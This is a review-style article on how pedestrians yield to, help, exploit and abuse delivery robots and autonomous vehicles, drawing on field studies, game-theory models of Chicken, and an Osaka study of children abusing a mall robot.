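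People gave way to the robots in both Seoul districts, but otherwise behaved differently. In the central business district, people hurried and hardly anyone stopped to look. The robots were only about 72 centimetres tall, and many people noticed them at the last moment and had to stop or swerve. In the other district, which had more homes and a slower pace, people stopped to watch, touched the sensors and sometimes playfully blocked a robot's way. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports that some also opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. A single figure for the whole city would hide these differences.

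Researchers who walk beside a robot may change how people behave around it. *A Service Robot in the Wild* (2024) reports anecdotally that people avoided coming closer to a robot when researchers stood near it. At the airport, Brown and colleagues often had to walk close to the robots, carrying cameras and accompanied by a member of the cleaning staff. If their presence had the same effect, their recordings would show fewer people approaching the robots than usual.

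### Six months in Pittsburgh

Observers in Pittsburgh tried to avoid this problem by waiting along the robots' routes instead of following them. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, studied a pilot that the city ran with the company Kiwibot from June to December 2021. They watched the robots operate for 25 hours over 16 sessions and interviewed eight pedestrians. The robots weighed about 15 kilograms, drove at up to 6.4 kilometres per hour and had a small screen that showed eyes or a short message.

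Customers ordered only nine deliveries during the pilot. The company sent the robots on another 1,400 trips without cargo, partly to create more encounters with people, and passers-by could not tell which robots were empty. Many of the routes followed wide or quiet pavements, so the pilot was a fairly easy test.

These robots stopped when someone came close and waited for the person to move. A woman in a wheelchair, who had stopped in the middle of a crossing to see what a robot would do, gave it the top score for safety because it stayed still until she was out of its way. The robots therefore did much of the yielding in Pittsburgh, whereas people did in Seoul. The most obvious explanation is how the robots were programmed, although the cities and crowds also differed. This explanation also fits the difference between the two gymnasium experiments.

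A robot that stops for everyone is easy to delay. When one stopped about half a metre from a mother and four children, all five gathered around it, and the smallest child asked why it had stopped. The mother needed more than a minute to get the children moving. On another day, two boys pushed a robot that was standing against a wall, then ran to a second one and stood in front of it with their hands on it until a Kiwibot employee came over. This was obstruction (deliberately standing or moving in a robot's way), but the boys were asking the robot whether it could see and hear them and seem to have been more curious than hostile.

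The robots delayed some people who were not reacting to them. A woman walking two small dogs stopped to photograph a robot, and the dogs began to bark and lunge. She stepped into the street to get them past it, a cyclist swerved around her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. The time those two lost counts towards pedestrian delay, the extra time that people's walks take because a robot is present. Someone labelling each path by how the person responded to the robot might well mark both pedestrians as neutral.

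Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near misses, and their field notes record no attacks on a robot. But residents and Kiwibot's operators reported 17 incidents over the whole pilot. These included seven people kicking a robot, three people flipping one over or throwing it into a dumpster, three cases of vandalism such as graffiti, and one robot running into a seated café customer. Researchers will usually miss events this rare, so a field study that finds no hostility in a few days is weak evidence that there will be none over several months.

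### Who helps a stuck robot

Many of the friendliest encounters begin when a robot needs help. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied people who helped Starship delivery robots in Tallinn, Estonia, where the robots were still fairly new to the streets. *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025) describes the fieldwork more fully. Dobrosovestnova watched the robots for one to two hours a day on four days in December 2021, sometimes from one spot and sometimes by following a robot on its delivery.

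During four days of observation, passers-by helped robots five times. Three times, a robot was stuck in snow, and a passer-by cleared the snow with a foot or gave the robot a gentle push. One person lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's path, and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot. Heavy snow covered the streets on two of the four days, so the robots needed help more often than they would have in milder weather.

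Few people in Tallinn ignored the robots completely. Passers-by stopped, took pictures and pointed the robots out to each other, and one person nudged a robot slightly off its path while photographing it. Dobrosovestnova saw no bullying, but she was there for eight hours at most, which is too short to rule out incidents like those in Pittsburgh.

To find out why people helped, she also analysed 194 posts about the robots on Instagram, Facebook and Twitter. Many called the robots cute, and some described rescuing one. Others thought helpers were giving a company free labour, or that its engineers needed to see the robots fail in order to improve them. These posts come from people who found the robots worth writing about, so they are better evidence of why some people help than of how many do.

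For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a robot that looked like a delivery robot on a campus in Sydney. Hidden operators steered it up to a puddle full of leaves and made it appear stuck. Two lenses on the robot then flipped open, and anyone who bent down and looked inside saw a picture of the puddle, a description of the problem and a request for help. Most of those who helped told the robot that it was safe to go on.

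Individuals or groups helped on 29 occasions in 15.5 hours. The researchers also used 15 minutes of video from each location to estimate how many people walked past per minute, so readers can work out how rare help was.

| Location | Hours | People per minute | People passing (estimate) | Acts of help | People passing per act of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement outside a faculty building | 6.5 | 7.3 | 2,850 | 14 | 200 |
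| Main path from public transport | 5.5 | 28.2 | 9,310 | 10 | 930 |
| Courtyard | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1,050 | 5 | 210 |
| Total | 15.5 | | 13,200 | 29 | 455 |

People in Sydney helped nearly twice an hour, compared with about once an hour in Tallinn. The hourly rate alone makes Sydney look more helpful, but help was rare there, with roughly 455 people walking past for each act of help. Dobrosovestnova did not count passers-by, so no similar figure exists for Tallinn. The robot in Sydney was also repeatedly stuck on purpose, whereas the robots in Tallinn got stuck only when something blocked their way.

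Most people in Sydney walked past without noticing the robot. Yu and colleagues tried to attract more attention, first by adding a waving flag and then a beep. The beep made more people look, but not many more helped.

The researchers also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and left. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but still walked on. Five of those nine felt they shouldn't interfere with someone else's property, and three thought it was a job for somebody qualified. So people may walk past a stuck robot out of politeness, and we can't tell from a label such as "neutral" whether they did.

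A clear request can help a stuck robot, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will free it. Late in the Pittsburgh pilot, a robot that had fallen into a grate sounded a siren and displayed a message asking for help. A woman on the phone came over, read the screen and pushed the robot free with her foot. Before the robots had such messages, a man with a dog used a stuck robot as a prop for a photograph and left it where it was.

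### Whether people get used to robots

If people give way to robots because robots are new to them, they should give way less as robots become familiar. Any behaviour a robot learned from early encounters would then go out of date. There is little evidence on this, and some of it suggests the opposite.

People seem to pay less attention to robots over time, at least indoors. *Robots in the Wild*, a study of how people use robots over long periods, cites an earlier trial in which people began to ignore a large guide robot in a hallway after a few days. Their comfort may not change as quickly, since Jafari and colleagues found no clear rise in comfort over five hallway encounters.

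Novelty doesn't guarantee attention either. Most people walked straight past Yu and colleagues' robot, though the researchers had expected it to attract a lot of interest because no mobile robots were operating on the campus or nearby. In Tallinn, where robots were also new, most people at least looked. People on a commute and people out in the snow in December may differ in how much time they have. In Seoul, familiarity wouldn't explain why the same office worker might ignore a robot in the midday rush and pat it on the way back from lunch.

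The best evidence that people can keep yielding to robots after the novelty wears off also comes from Seoul. To avoid novelty effects, Cheon and Shin chose districts where the robots had been running for over a year, and pedestrians there still stepped aside. But the researchers did not observe the first weeks, so they could not compare this with how people behaved at the start. They also don't know what would have happened if the robots had stopped honking.

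Familiarity seemed to change how people who worked on the street made room for the robots. Casual passers-by called the robots cute, while couriers and other street workers more often used *giteukhada*, a Korean word of praise that an older person might use for a child who has done an errand well. The workers also knew the robots' habits; one delivery driver, for example, said that two robots came past together at lunchtime and that he moved his cart aside for them. After long experience he still gave way, but he had learned to do it in advance, whereas someone seeing the robots for the first time might have jumped aside at the last moment. An overhead camera might not record his response, because his cart would already be out of the way when the robots arrived.

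Researchers need to go back to the same people to measure habituation properly. In *Living with Robots*, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007) followed the same volunteers for five weeks to study how close they preferred a robot to come. Following strangers in the street is much harder. None of the observers in Seoul, Pittsburgh, Tallinn or Sydney tracked how the same passers-by responded from one week to the next, and the Bonn software could not recognise anyone who came back.

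The Bonn data could still provide a partial answer, because each path has a timestamp. If the staff and students who crossed the two sites were getting used to the robots, the share of paths labelled as avoidance should be lower in the last days with a given robot than in the first. Agrawal and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would not track individuals, but many of the same people probably walked past every day.

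People may also learn what to expect of a robot long before they stop noticing it. *A Service Robot in the Wild* reports that people who had once seen the robot move in response to them expected it to react every time, and some thought it was broken when it stayed still.

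## Testing and exploiting a machine that always stops

Someone who knows that a machine will always stop can walk in front of it and lose no time. The robots in Pittsburgh stopped whenever a person came close, but few people there gained anything by delaying one. At a busy crossing, whoever waits loses a few seconds, so people who have learned that a vehicle will stop have a reason to go first. If everyone does, they block every path and the vehicle never gets across, which is another way the freezing robot problem can arise.

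A pedestrian who steps in front of a human driver has to consider that the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to brake. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball argues that autonomous vehicles remove this doubt, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" wherever the vehicle has room to brake. They may even gain by acting unpredictably, because stepping into the street could be enough to slow a cautious car.

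People also stop machines just to see what will happen, as two boys did in Pittsburgh and children did with a robot in a shopping mall. This testing delays the machine as much as exploitation does, but the person usually loses time too, so saving time can't be the reason.

### The game of Chicken

Game theorists describe the contest at a crossing with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose a person and a machine would reach the same point at the same moment, and each must either go or yield. Yielding costs the person *d* seconds. If both go, they collide, and *C* is the longest delay the person would accept to avoid that. The person's losses are then:

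| | Machine yields | Machine goes |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields | *d* | *d* |
| Person goes | 0 | *C* |

If the machine goes with probability *p*, a person who goes loses *pC* seconds on average, while a person who yields always loses *d*. The person is indifferent between the two when

$$p=\frac{d}{C}$$

Suppose yielding delays a person by one second. If a collision is as bad as a three-second delay, the person is indifferent between yielding and going when the machine goes in one encounter out of three. If a collision is as bad as a 100-second delay, the point of indifference falls to one encounter in 100. The person does better to yield only if the machine goes more often than this.

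A machine that always yields has a *p* of zero. The person then risks nothing by going first, so that is always their best choice, however much they would dislike a collision. Making the machine heavier or more frightening would not change this, as long as people trusted it to stop.

A machine that sometimes goes instead of stopping can deter people from exploiting it, but only by causing some collisions. If each party goes just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going and yielding, both go at once with probability (*d*/*C*)², where, for either party, yielding means a delay of *d* and a collision is as bad as a delay of *C*. When *d* is one second, that is one encounter in nine if *C* is three seconds, and one in 10,000 if *C* is 100 seconds.

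### Playing one step at a time

Real pedestrians and vehicles approach each other gradually, and each can watch what the other is doing, so neither makes just one choice. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) therefore turned Chicken into a series of small games called Sequential Chicken.

The two players approach the crossing point at right angles, along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). They crash if both are on one of the last two squares, numbered 1 and 0. There are two crash squares because a player moving fast could jump over a single one. A player who avoids a crash loses only the time it takes to get through.

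Let *y* be the number of squares the vehicle has left and *x* the number the pedestrian has left. The value of their position, meaning what each can expect to gain or lose from there, is

$$v_{y,x}=v\begin{bmatrix}v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2}\\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2}\end{bmatrix}$$

The four entries are the positions the players could reach next. The vehicle moves slowly in the top row and fast in the bottom row, while the pedestrian moves slowly in the left column and fast in the right. The *v* in front of the matrix is the average result when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. A computer works backward from positions where the result is known, such as a crash.

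The last chance to avoid a crash comes when both players are three squares away. If one moves slowly and the other fast, the fast one gets through first. If both move fast, they land on square 1 together and crash. If both move slowly, they reach square 2 together, and every combination of moves from there also ends in a crash. Both yielding is therefore as bad as both going. If each player yields with probability *s*, the other is indifferent when

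$$sC+(1-s)d=(1-s)C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{C-d}{2C-d}$$

With a delay of one second and a collision penalty of 100, each player yields with a probability of 49.7%, so the last move is close to a coin toss. If the collision penalty is only three seconds, the probability falls to 40%.

Far from the crossing point, going fast is less risky because the other player still has several turns to give way. The chance of yielding on each turn therefore starts low and rises toward one half as the players get closer. Once one player slows and the other doesn't, they are no longer tied, and both go fast for the rest of the encounter. The chance that someone has yielded by the end is close to 100% but never reaches it, so even two players who make no mistakes will occasionally crash.

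The model leaves out steering, signals and complete stops. Leaving out stops matters most for safety, because a real machine two squares from a collision can usually still brake.

### A real vehicle at a fifth of a metre per second

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with a real vehicle and 27 volunteers, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. The vehicle carried one passenger and had a top speed of 0.2 metres per second. To slow the volunteers by a similar ratio, the researchers made them take small steps and put one foot in every floor tile.

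Every half second, the controller estimated when the person and the vehicle would each reach the point where their paths crossed. If the times were close enough for a collision, it used Sequential Chicken to choose full or half speed. The researchers had removed pedestrians from the images that the vehicle normally used to detect obstacles, so it would not stop for anyone automatically. An experimenter in the seat held down a switch that cut power to the motors when released.

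Volunteers read in the printed instructions that the vehicle would change its speed to let them pass or try to pass in front of them, as a human driver would. They also read that the passenger would abort the crossing if anyone was at risk. The volunteer would then count as "dead" and fail that crossing.

Soni and Fox recorded 572 observations in which a pedestrian and a vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian went first in 57% of them and the vehicle in 43%. These percentages don't show who would usually go first, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer whenever the pedestrian went first and further away whenever the vehicle did. This procedure produces many close encounters, but it also pushes both percentages toward 50%.

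The pattern of yielding is more informative. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded four metres from the crossing point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it, unless the vehicle yielded first. The model reproduced this pattern well, but less so in the last metre, where it predicted that about half of people would yield at each step and nearly everyone did.

The best fit required a collision penalty of only three seconds. Soni and Fox expect people in real traffic to set the penalty far higher, perhaps at millions of seconds. They had programmed the vehicle with a penalty of 100 seconds, based on earlier experiments.

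This is partly because a collision with this vehicle would probably not have hurt anyone. In simulations from *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), pedestrians yielded more than 60% of the time when a vehicle was within five metres and moving faster than 2.5 metres per second. Soni and Fox's vehicle moved at less than a tenth of that speed. The volunteers also knew that someone was ready to stop the vehicle.

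The three seconds may reflect people's discomfort at having a vehicle very close to them, rather than how much they wanted to avoid a collision. The model applies the penalty whenever both parties are in the crash squares, whether or not they touch, and people could well accept a delay of about three seconds to avoid that discomfort. Soni and Fox suggest this too, but their data can't show whether the three seconds reflect discomfort or a collision that people did not fear.

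Earlier experiments show that estimates of how bad people consider a crash, compared with a delay, depend heavily on the setting. In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020), pairs of people in a laboratory walked toward a crossing point and tried to get past it as soon as possible. Their behaviour in the 14 games with usable tracking data implied that they considered a crash about as bad as a delay of half a turn, where a turn lasted less than a tenth of a second. A review, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022), puts the equivalent delay at about three seconds for pairs of walkers, but nearly infinite for people who met a virtual car in virtual reality.

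This number varies too much to be a fixed property of pedestrians, so a street vehicle shouldn't be programmed with the value measured using a slow vehicle in a laboratory. Soni and Fox's experiment supports the model's account of when people give way as they approach. It doesn't show that a vehicle makes better progress by playing Chicken, because it included no comparison with a vehicle that always yielded.

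The experimenter had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. Afterwards, the volunteers involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the person holding the switch, and that they would not have been so aggressive without this safeguard. Three stops are few, and people may give a flattering explanation for a near miss. Still, these accounts match the one-shot game's prediction that people will go when they are confident that the vehicle will stop. The volunteers were relying on a human operator, but an automatic brake that never failed would give people the same confidence.

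### A car that punishes bullying

A machine can also make pushing ahead unprofitable without risking a collision, if it meets the same person again. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in an online game. A player and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Each player played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

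The 18 players in the control group met a cautious car that waited when the player had the right of way and backed off the bridge whenever the player drove onto it. Cooper and colleagues counted a player as bullying if they forced the car back when it had the right of way, or blocked it until time ran out.

For the other 37 players, the car drove the same way until a player bullied it. It then honked, and in the next round it drove onto the bridge first and blocked the way for about 18 seconds. If the player respected the right of way in that round, the car went back to cooperating.

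The researchers calculated the punishment with a method from game theory in which one player, the leader, commits to a policy and the other responds as profitably as possible. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg gave his name to games of this kind. If $\pi_A$ is the car's policy and $M(\pi_A)$ is the person's best response, a Stackelberg punishment solves

$$\max_{\pi_A}V_A(\pi_A,M(\pi_A))\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_B(\pi_A,M(\pi_A))\le\theta$$

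Here $V_A$ is the car's expected reward and $V_B$ is the person's. The car maximizes its expected reward while keeping the person's at or below a limit θ, which Cooper and colleagues set at two cents. Without this limit, the most profitable policy for the car was to go first every time, even when the person had the right of way. The harshest punishment was to block the bridge forever. The limit produced a policy between these two extremes.

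Players gained very little by bullying the car. In the simplified game that the researchers used for their calculations, crossing first earned about 12 cents and crossing second about 10, so a player who bullied the car gained about two cents and then lost at least eight in the next round.

| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 18 | 37 |
| Never bullied | 2 | 6 |
| Bullied once | 0 | 14 |
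| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

In the control group, everyone who bullied the car once did it again. Of the 31 players who bullied the punishing car, 14 (45%) stopped after one attempt. This difference would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016), although the groups were small. More than half tried again after being punished, but the researchers report that most stopped after a few rounds.

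One control player wrote that they did whatever suited them because the car was "completely submissive". Only 32% of the control group described their own driving as fair, compared with 73% of those who met the punishing car. Punishing players did not seem to make the car less fair in their eyes, since 85% of those who met the punishing car called its driving fair, close to the 91% in the control group.

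The horn complicates the comparison because some players may have stopped in response to the honking alone, although their comments mostly mention the lost money. The honking signaled an objection, and according to the researchers, without it people did not understand why the car was behaving as it did.

The method also depends on meeting the same person again straight away. A delivery robot mostly meets strangers, so it would have to recognise people to punish the right ones. Otherwise, it would delay a passer-by for what someone else had done. Camara and Fox warn that models of individual pedestrians would need people's consent under European data protection law, and that treating people differently by age, gender or clothing could amount to discrimination.

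### Whether people exploit cautious vehicles outside the laboratory

Camara and Fox write only that pedestrians "may" take advantage of vehicles that always stop, based on a questionnaire, a video analysis and a theoretical model. Later experiments give the idea some support. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) had 36 people cross virtual streets in a game where breaking the rules could earn them money, and the participants jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles. But Şahin and colleagues also argue that the usual prediction of bullying leaves out other people on the street, whose disapproval can discourage someone from stepping out even when the car is sure to stop.

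Exploitation may come mainly from people who already drive or walk aggressively. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated vehicle than of a human-driven one, while moderate and defensive drivers were not. Moderate drivers were still more likely to behave aggressively toward the automated vehicle, so the groups do not differ sharply. If pedestrians differ in the same way, a vehicle could get through most encounters easily but lose a lot of time to a few people.

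Some people are more careful around automated vehicles. Pedestrians surveyed for *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* gave more cautious answers about automated vehicles than about ordinary ones in all but one scenario. A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five rides in Waymo robotaxis and saw pedestrians and drivers keep their distance from them. People can exploit a car that always stops only once they trust it to stop, and in 2023 many seemed unsure whether it would slow down at all.

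By late 2025, Waymo had decided that its cars were too cautious. Chris Ludwick, a senior manager, said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", and that it needed to do this to expand in San Francisco. He said cars that are too passive become disruptive.

This is good evidence that excessive caution causes problems in traffic, but weaker evidence that people exploit it. One regular passenger told Bindley that her robotaxi had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. The robotaxi would not drive around the car, but nobody was taking advantage of it. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi passengers in China, who also complained about over-cautious driving. Passengers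 can describe how this feels, but 18 interviews can't show how often other road users exploit it.

Robotaxis also don't always yield. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that a Washington Post columnist filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week that did not stop for him at a crosswalk. The company told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. A pedestrian therefore can't be sure that the car will stop, and *p* in the game is no longer zero.

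None of these reports compares how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossing. Researchers could count this from video, recording how close each vehicle was and whether it had to brake. Repeating the count after a software change like Waymo's would show whether people become more careful when the cars become more assertive. For now, the best-supported conclusion is that some people will exploit a cautious machine when they have something to gain and know it will stop, but how many do so on real streets is unknown.

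The answer also matters for training, because a robot that learns from its own encounters will learn from people who have already adapted to its stopping.

### Whether a machine should sometimes refuse to yield

In the model, a vehicle that never risks a collision makes no progress, but the risk it needs to take can be tiny. If people would wait a million seconds to avoid a collision, a vehicle that fails to stop once in a million encounters makes them indifferent between waiting one second and going first.

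The threat deters people only if they know about it and take it seriously. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from zero by watching vehicles pass. If people decided that the vehicles always stopped, and they walked in front of the fleet a million times a day, it would hit about one person a day. Those people might well be children, or adults who had not seen the vehicle, and the threat would not have deterred them.

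Camara and Fox call deliberately provoking crashes undesirable and unethical. They note that a death caused by a deliberate programming decision might count as murder, whereas one caused by a programming error would not. A policy of occasional collisions would also undermine one of the main benefits of driverless cars, which is that they crash less often. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. That figure excludes near misses, though, and a CNN investigation described in Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

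Camara and Fox therefore propose replacing the rare crash with smaller penalties that happen more often. They mention horns and jets of water as options under debate, but chose to explore moving uncomfortably close to people who push ahead. The formula for Chicken shows how often a vehicle would have to do this. If people dislike the discomfort as much as a three-second wait, and yielding means waiting one second, the vehicle must crowd them in at least a third of encounters to deter them. If they mind the discomfort less than the wait, even crowding them every time won't deter them.

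Making people uncomfortable in a third of encounters would affect many people, and could put some of them in danger. Moving close to someone as a warning can bring them into what Camara and Fox call the trust zone, where the person can no longer get out of the way but the vehicle can still brake. A fault in the brakes or in the vehicle's tracking of the person would then lead to an injury. The vehicle would also have to distinguish someone who is pushing ahead from someone who can't move any faster.

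The proposal also raises the question of who should give way. Cooper and colleagues' car enforced a right-of-way rule that the players understood, which may be why so few thought its punishment unfair. No similar rule gives a delivery robot priority over a walker on a pavement. A robot that refused to yield there would save the company time by delaying pedestrians, and the robots in Seoul already did much the same by honking at people until they moved.

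Some developers think the public has to adapt. One interviewed for *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* wondered whether people would have to be told "not to walk out in front of cars". Millard-Ball's model also suggests that pedestrians might benefit from behaviour that looks like exploitation to a robotaxi company. According to UC Santa Cruz, he thinks cars that always yield could encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, although the cars would be slower in city traffic.

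If vehicles can threaten people, whoever has the heavier one gains an advantage. In Soni and Fox's discussion of players of unequal strength, the stronger player yields less and wins more often. Camara and Fox suggest that this could make it rational to buy a large, heavy car, and that governments might need to tax such cars to prevent an arms race.

These objections rule out deliberate collisions anywhere and make deliberate crowding a poor choice for robots on pavements. The case for assertiveness is better when a vehicle has a recognised right of way and can use it without endangering anyone, for example by moving off promptly when its turn comes. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. This surprised him, but it saved the car time without making him give way.

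A robot can also yield only to people who are ahead of it, as Vassallo and colleagues' adaptive robot did. People hardly ever took the lead from that robot when it started ahead. However, unlike Cooper and colleagues' players, these participants had no reward for crossing quickly, so a commuter rushing for a train might push harder.

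## Children who blocked and hit a robot in a shopping mall

Children in a shopping mall in Osaka repeatedly blocked a robot, and some kicked and punched it. They gained neither time nor money by blocking it, whereas players in Cooper and colleagues' game could earn a cent or two by bullying the car. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a 2015 study of these children by the roboticists Dražen Brščić, Hiroyuki Kidokoro, Yoshitaka Suehiro and Takayuki Kanda. The team recorded what the children did, built a statistical model of when abuse occurred, and programmed the robot to leave before the abuse started.

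The robot was a Robovie-II, a humanoid on wheels. It was 1.2 metres tall, about the height of a seven-year-old, and 60 centimetres wide (Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues, 2012, *A Framework with a Pedestrian Simulator for Deploying Robots*). During the observations, an operator drove it around the mall by remote control, as if it were on patrol. When somebody stood in its way, it politely asked them to step aside. If they stayed where they were, it went off in the opposite direction, so a child could make it talk and then turn back just by standing still.

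The Osaka team could follow everyone in the hall because their institute, ATR, had installed a tracking system there. According to ATR's *Datasets from the ATC shopping center*, the system has 49 three-dimensional range sensors covering about 900 square metres. It continuously records each person's position, height, speed, direction of movement and the direction they are facing. The robot used height to tell children from adults.

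ATR also lets researchers use 92 days of these records, from October 2012 to November 2013. Developers can therefore train a robot on human paths recorded in the same hall where children attacked a robot. A delivery robot on a pavement has no sensors overhead to track the people around it. Shiomi and colleagues also used sensors in the building for an earlier mall robot, because the robot's own sensors could not easily measure the positions of distant people.

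### What the children did

Robot abuse means persistent obstruction, insults or violence directed at a robot. This excludes the many people who step in front of a robot once to see what it will do. The Osaka team saw some children keep blocking the robot after it had asked them to move. Others insulted it, and one child called it an idiot eight times. Children also kicked, punched and shook it, and on a couple of occasions one hit its head with a bottle. Blocking often escalated into violence, so the same child might do several of these things.

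The researchers labelled 185 interactions between people and the robot and judged 19 of them (10%) to be abusive. Children were responsible for all 19. The 10% covers only people who interacted with the robot, so it is a poor estimate of how many people walking through the mall would abuse one.

Children were also much more likely than adults to interact with the robot at all. In the data the team used for their simulations, 35% of children stopped to interact, compared with 4% of adults. If nine adults passed for every child, about as many adults as children would have stopped, and the absence of abuse by adults would be quite informative. If there were fewer adults, this would be less informative, because hardly any of them would have stopped.

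Adults sometimes obstruct robots too. Shiomi and colleagues include a photograph of an adult deliberately blocking their robot in a mall. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) cites other studies in which adults abused robots. Kiwibot's operators reported incidents in Pittsburgh that included people throwing or tipping robots over.

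The figure of 4% also can't tell us how often adults stop for robots in general. In an earlier trial, Shiomi and colleagues' robot roamed a mall corridor and gave information about shops to people who came up to it. They analysed 266 walking paths from one hour:

| What the person did | Paths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Walked up to the robot and stopped to talk | 70 | 26% |
| Stopped further away to watch | 69 | 26% |
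| Slowed down to look, without stopping | 11 | 4% |
| Only avoided a collision | 116 | 44% |

Fewer than half of these people just walked past. Shiomi and colleagues don't separate adults from children, so an unusually young crowd could explain some of the difference. But the robots' jobs probably explain more of it, because one robot offered something to people who stopped, while the other needed them to move out of its way.

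A robot's job may also affect how children treat it. A child can obstruct a patrolling robot by standing in front of it, but this doesn't obstruct a robot that stands still and answers questions, because its customers are supposed to stand there.

### Changing the words, and pushing through

The Osaka team first varied what the robot said when children blocked it, but this did not stop the abuse. Nishiwaki and colleagues, two of whom worked on the Osaka study, later wrote that polite, strong and emotional words had all failed to work well.

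The robot could do little to enforce its spoken requests. When a child ignored one, the robot turned around, and watching that may have been more fun than stepping aside. When researchers asked children why they had abused the robot, they mostly cited curiosity and enjoyment. Hearing the robot say something new gives a curious child another reason to stay in the way.

The team also tried having the robot push through instead of stopping, but children soon learned to defeat this as well. The attempt was a small real-world test of the idea that a machine should sometimes refuse to yield. In the game of Chicken, going first always carries a threat because the other player loses heavily in a collision. But a robot that is safe around small children can't push hard enough to hurt them, so a child who stands firm loses nothing, and the robot could have made the threat real only by becoming dangerous.

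Assertive driving may still work with people who are trying to get somewhere. A driver who meets a robotaxi at a junction, for example, will usually go along with whatever gets both of them through. But a child playing with a robot isn't trying to get past it, so making the encounter more efficient gives the child no reason to stop.

### Estimating the risk

Since the robot could not talk or push its way out, the team set out to predict abuse early enough for it to leave. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that something will happen. If *P* is the probability of abuse, *n* is the number of other children present and *t* is how long the interaction has lasted in seconds, then

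$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=-3.084+0.5935\,n+0.003218\,t$$

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that abuse happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To turn a log-odds value *L* back into a probability, we calculate

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

For a child who has been with the robot for 30 seconds with one other child present, the log-odds are −3.084 + 0.594 + 0.097, or about −2.394, which gives a probability of 0.084. With three other children present, the probability nearly triples.

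| Other children | Seconds with the robot | Log-odds | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −2.987 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 30 | −2.394 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 30 | −1.207 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 200 | −1.847 | 0.136 |

The published study mistakenly gives a risk of 0.048 for a child with one other child after 30 seconds. Its own coefficients give that figure for a child alone, and a little less than twice that for a child with one other child.

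In this model, the presence of other children matters much more than time. Each additional child multiplies the odds of abuse by 1.81, about as much as three extra minutes with the robot. A child alone with the robot would have to stay for 16 minutes for the predicted chance of abuse to reach one half, while a child with five others would have to stay for 36 seconds. Both cases may lie well outside what the researchers observed, so they illustrate how the formula behaves better than they predict what children would do.

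We can't infer the causes of abuse from the coefficients. Other children may encourage a child to hit the robot, but they may also gather because someone is already hitting it. Interaction time is even harder to interpret. Obstruction has to last a while to count as persistent, so a long interaction may be either a warning of abuse or a result of it.

The number of children is the more useful of the two warning signs because the robot can count them before anyone misbehaves. It can use this warning without knowing what causes the misbehavior.

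The size of each effect must also be quite uncertain, because there were only 19 cases of abuse. Later research at least supports the importance of other children. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, analysed 12 hours of data on 522 children and found that children were more likely to approach a robot when others were present, and more likely to abuse it when another child was doing so.

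The formula does not include adults, although IEEE Spectrum reports that abuse happened mainly when no adults were nearby. The robot takes adults into account in the next step, when it decides where to go.

### Choosing where to go

The escape planner first sorts everyone in the hall into children and adults. It counts anyone shorter than 1.38 metres, roughly the average height of a ten-year-old in Japan, as a child. (IEEE Spectrum rounds this to 1.4 metres.) The rule is crude but suits the problem fairly well, because in related interviews the children who had abused the robot were between four and nine. It could mistake an adult who crouches to look at the robot, or who uses a wheelchair, for a child, and it would count a tall eleven-year-old as an adult.

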